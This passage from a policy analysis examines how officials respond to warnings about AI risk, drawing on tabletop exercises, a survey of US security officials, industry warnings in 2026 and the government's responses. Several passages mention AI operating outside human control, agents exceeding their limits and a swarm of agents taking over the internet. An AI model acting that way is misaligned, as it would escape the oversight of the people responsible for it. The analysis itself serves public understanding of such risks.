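RAND Europe has since worked with more senior people. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large cyberattacks. Misuse by familiar attackers is easier to believe than a loss of control, so the scenario is a weaker test of whether officials will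 heed a warning.

The best evidence about American officials comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 111 people who work on security. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' government experience. The table gives the answers most relevant to warning.

| Question | Answers |
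|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| Would reliable warning signs precede AI with human-level ability in all domains? | 39% were confident and 39% were sceptical |
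| Could operators detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour? | 48% said it depended entirely on implementation; 26% thought it difficult or impossible |
| What are the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats? | 59% named the speed of response |

In written comments, respondents said there was no framework for deciding what to do when a sign of lost control over AI appeared. Several worried that the government lacked the expertise to assess AI systems and had to rely on the companies' own claims. One suggested that current efforts were still aimed at the problems of 2023.

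These respondents were already unusually receptive. IST recruited them through professional networks and their acquaintances, sent 350 invitations and paid $150 for a completed survey. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who care about AI risk. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a treasury official or a general who has never worked on the subject would respond.

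The question about human control was also vague. Respondents could take it to mean that one agent had left its test environment or that humans had permanently lost power over machines, which may explain some of the wide spread in their answers.

About 34 of the survey's respondents, or 31% of the full sample, put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The foreword calls this a majority of respondents, but it is a majority (61%) only of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. Many of the others said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level, and an official who can't name one has no obvious point at which to act.

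The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the incidents all came after the survey closed and would have influenced the results. However, the attack on Hugging Face happened before the survey closed and only became public afterwards. Repeating the survey would show whether a real incident changes officials' minds more than an argument does, as Dahl's work would suggest.

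### The warnings of summer 2026

The incidents prompted a series of public warnings from people inside the industry. In the first, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies wrote that AI capabilities might soon exceed people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, count more than 1,300 signatories and describe the letter as a deliberate echo of Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

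In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build systems they could not control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also briefed Congress.

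The table sets the main warnings beside what the US government did.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | | President Trump created a voluntary 30-day safety review for new models |
| July and August | AI employees signed the open letter | A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general told it to preserve records |
| 10 September | Coxon had resigned that week | Trump said he had no concerns about human extinction from AI |
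| 12–14 September | Amodei published his essay | Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president |
| 25 September | | The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue |
| 29 September | | Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors |

The warnings reached their audience, since reporters asked the president directly about extinction. In Ikani's terms, communication succeeded or nearly did, but the analysis was weaker. Amodei gave a time period and a kind of event, which makes his warning much easier to judge than most. Hubinger gave a probability, but other experts would give very different ones, and nobody can check any of them against past cases.

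The political response is harder to judge because Trump did give a reason. He said that failing to win the race in AI would put the United States "in a very bad position", and he sees China as the rival. This is an argument about the downsides of acting, similar to the one companies make against pausing alone. It does not explain why he had no concerns at all, since someone can believe that a danger is real and still think that stopping would be worse.

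Trump's view carried unusual weight, as Ikani and colleagues' account of the American system would predict. Michael Garcia, who had left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz of "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said that technology executives call Trump when they dislike a proposed policy, and that policies are then changed or dropped. Some people in the administration wanted to do more, according to former officials, but their receptiveness mattered less than Trump's.

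Sanger and Volz contrast this with the "1 percent doctrine" that Vice President Dick Cheney adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under it, the government had to act on even a remote chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. The doctrine shows how far a recent disaster can lower the standard of proof. It is a poor model because it doesn't consider the downsides of a response or whether the response would work. The same administration went to war in Iraq over weapons it never found.

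The responses in late September went further than Trump's words earlier in the month. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce it in court. The agreement with China committed the two governments to talk again by November, and Reuters reported that they used different names for the dialogue. Both steps demanded little and neither required anyone to slow down, so they are weak evidence that the warnings had persuaded Trump. They may still help if an incident crosses a border and officials need to know whom to call.

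Policy had changed less by November than the number of warnings might suggest. In October, Trump had appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". But TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes the same basic policy of voluntary screening before release and executive orders that limit state regulation. The screening does not cover open models.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the result makes it harder to attribute the alarm to a few campaigners.

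### When the people who warn also sell the product

Unlike military analysts, who do not build the enemy's weapons, many of the people who warn about AI build it, own shares in companies that do, or both. Their critics and supporters draw opposite conclusions from this.

Warnings from people inside AI companies may deserve extra weight because insiders know more and have something to lose. They see internal tests and incidents that outsiders learn about months later, if ever. A chief executive who says that his product might be catastrophic invites regulation and may frighten customers. Courts similarly give more weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it.

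One reason to discount these warnings is that a frightening one can be good for business, because investors may take it as a sign that the product is powerful. Strict rules may also hurt smaller rivals and suit a large company that can afford to follow them. Yann LeCun told TVW that he considers the capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, dismissed Coxon's warnings as a media operation designed to scare the public. Continuing to build the systems also undermines the warnings, as Coxon himself complained.

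The likelihood ratio helps to separate the two cases. Suppose a company would publish a general warning with probability 0.8 if it had evidence of serious danger and 0.6 if it did not. The warning's ratio is only about 1.3. If the same company would cancel a profitable release with probability 0.3 if it had such evidence and 0.03 if it did not, the cancellation's ratio is 10. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to what the person issuing a warning gives up than to how alarming the warning sounds.

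Amodei's essay is mixed evidence by this standard. He asked for a slowdown that would also bind his competitors, which would hurt Anthropic less than stopping alone. However, Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company whether or not others did. Coxon gave up more by resigning, since NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has less to gain from advertising any company's models.

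Making a personal sacrifice to give a warning is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong. Former OpenAI employees worried about safety founded Anthropic, and it has attracted people who share that worry. Some of its staff would probably have estimated a high risk of extinction before they saw any internal evidence. Decision-makers therefore learn more from a description of what alarmed employees than from a list of those who are alarmed.

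The same suspicion applies to people who reject the warnings. Jensen Huang, who said that the cybersecurity industry had stirred up the fear, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Stalin was wrong to ignore the evidence because of Churchill's motive. He could have checked the evidence against his own reports from the border.

Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, but they still have reputations to protect. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median AI researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", citing surveys by AI Impacts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. Scher gave only the higher figure, and a twofold difference is large enough to mention.

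### Measures that could raise receptivity

The most direct remedy for distrust of AI companies is to give governments the means to check the companies' claims. Respondents to IST's survey repeatedly said that the government could not test AI systems independently. The Ukraine case supports this remedy indirectly, because France and Germany had to decide how far to trust American intelligence whose sources they could not fully inspect. Nobody has tested whether officials believe an independent evaluator more readily than a company, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's earlier risk report shows that outsiders with access will contradict a developer.

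An easier way to persuade decision-makers is to publish the evidence along with the warning. The United States did this to an unusual degree before the invasion of Ukraine. The disclosures helped to prepare a common response, but they did not convince the French and German governments beforehand. An AI developer could release the records of an incident with only the dangerous technical details removed, so that other experts could judge whether the agents or the test environment were at fault.

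Exercises may help officials take an unfamiliar danger seriously, which is consistent with Davis's advice to involve them in the analysis. So far, the evidence is mostly what participants said on the day of the exercise. Organizers could test the effect better by inviting more officials than there are places, choosing participants by lot, and asking all the invited officials six months later whether their ministry has named a person to handle an AI incident.

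Warnings could also come with a probability and a suggested question. Probabilities helped in the road-salting experiment, where people made the same choice many times. An official deciding about AI has no such practice, and 24% of the survey's respondents were too uncertain to say how much catastrophic risk would be acceptable. Ritika Verma suggested a more modest aim in an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, saying that policymakers need to know what to ask but do not need to master the technical details. For example, a minister can ask a company, "Could you stop this system tonight, and who would do it?" without taking a view on the risk of extinction.

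Making the first step less burdensome probably has the best support from past cases. Zelensky resisted public alarm that would have damaged the economy, and the Israeli government hesitated in 1973 over a second expensive mobilisation. Trump accepted a voluntary accord in the same month he rejected guardrails. Officials could prepare a series of small measures, such as closer monitoring or a short halt to one kind of test, and take them while still in doubt. However, a government might take the easiest step and treat the matter as settled.

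The choice of messenger also matters, if Meyer and his co-authors are right that people listen to sources they know. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led early military AI projects at the Pentagon, co-wrote the foreword to IST's survey, and defence officials may believe him more readily than a chief executive or a campaigner. But in Washington, Garcia's account suggests that a warning has to reach the president through someone he trusts. The people who now have that access include executives who use it to stop new rules.
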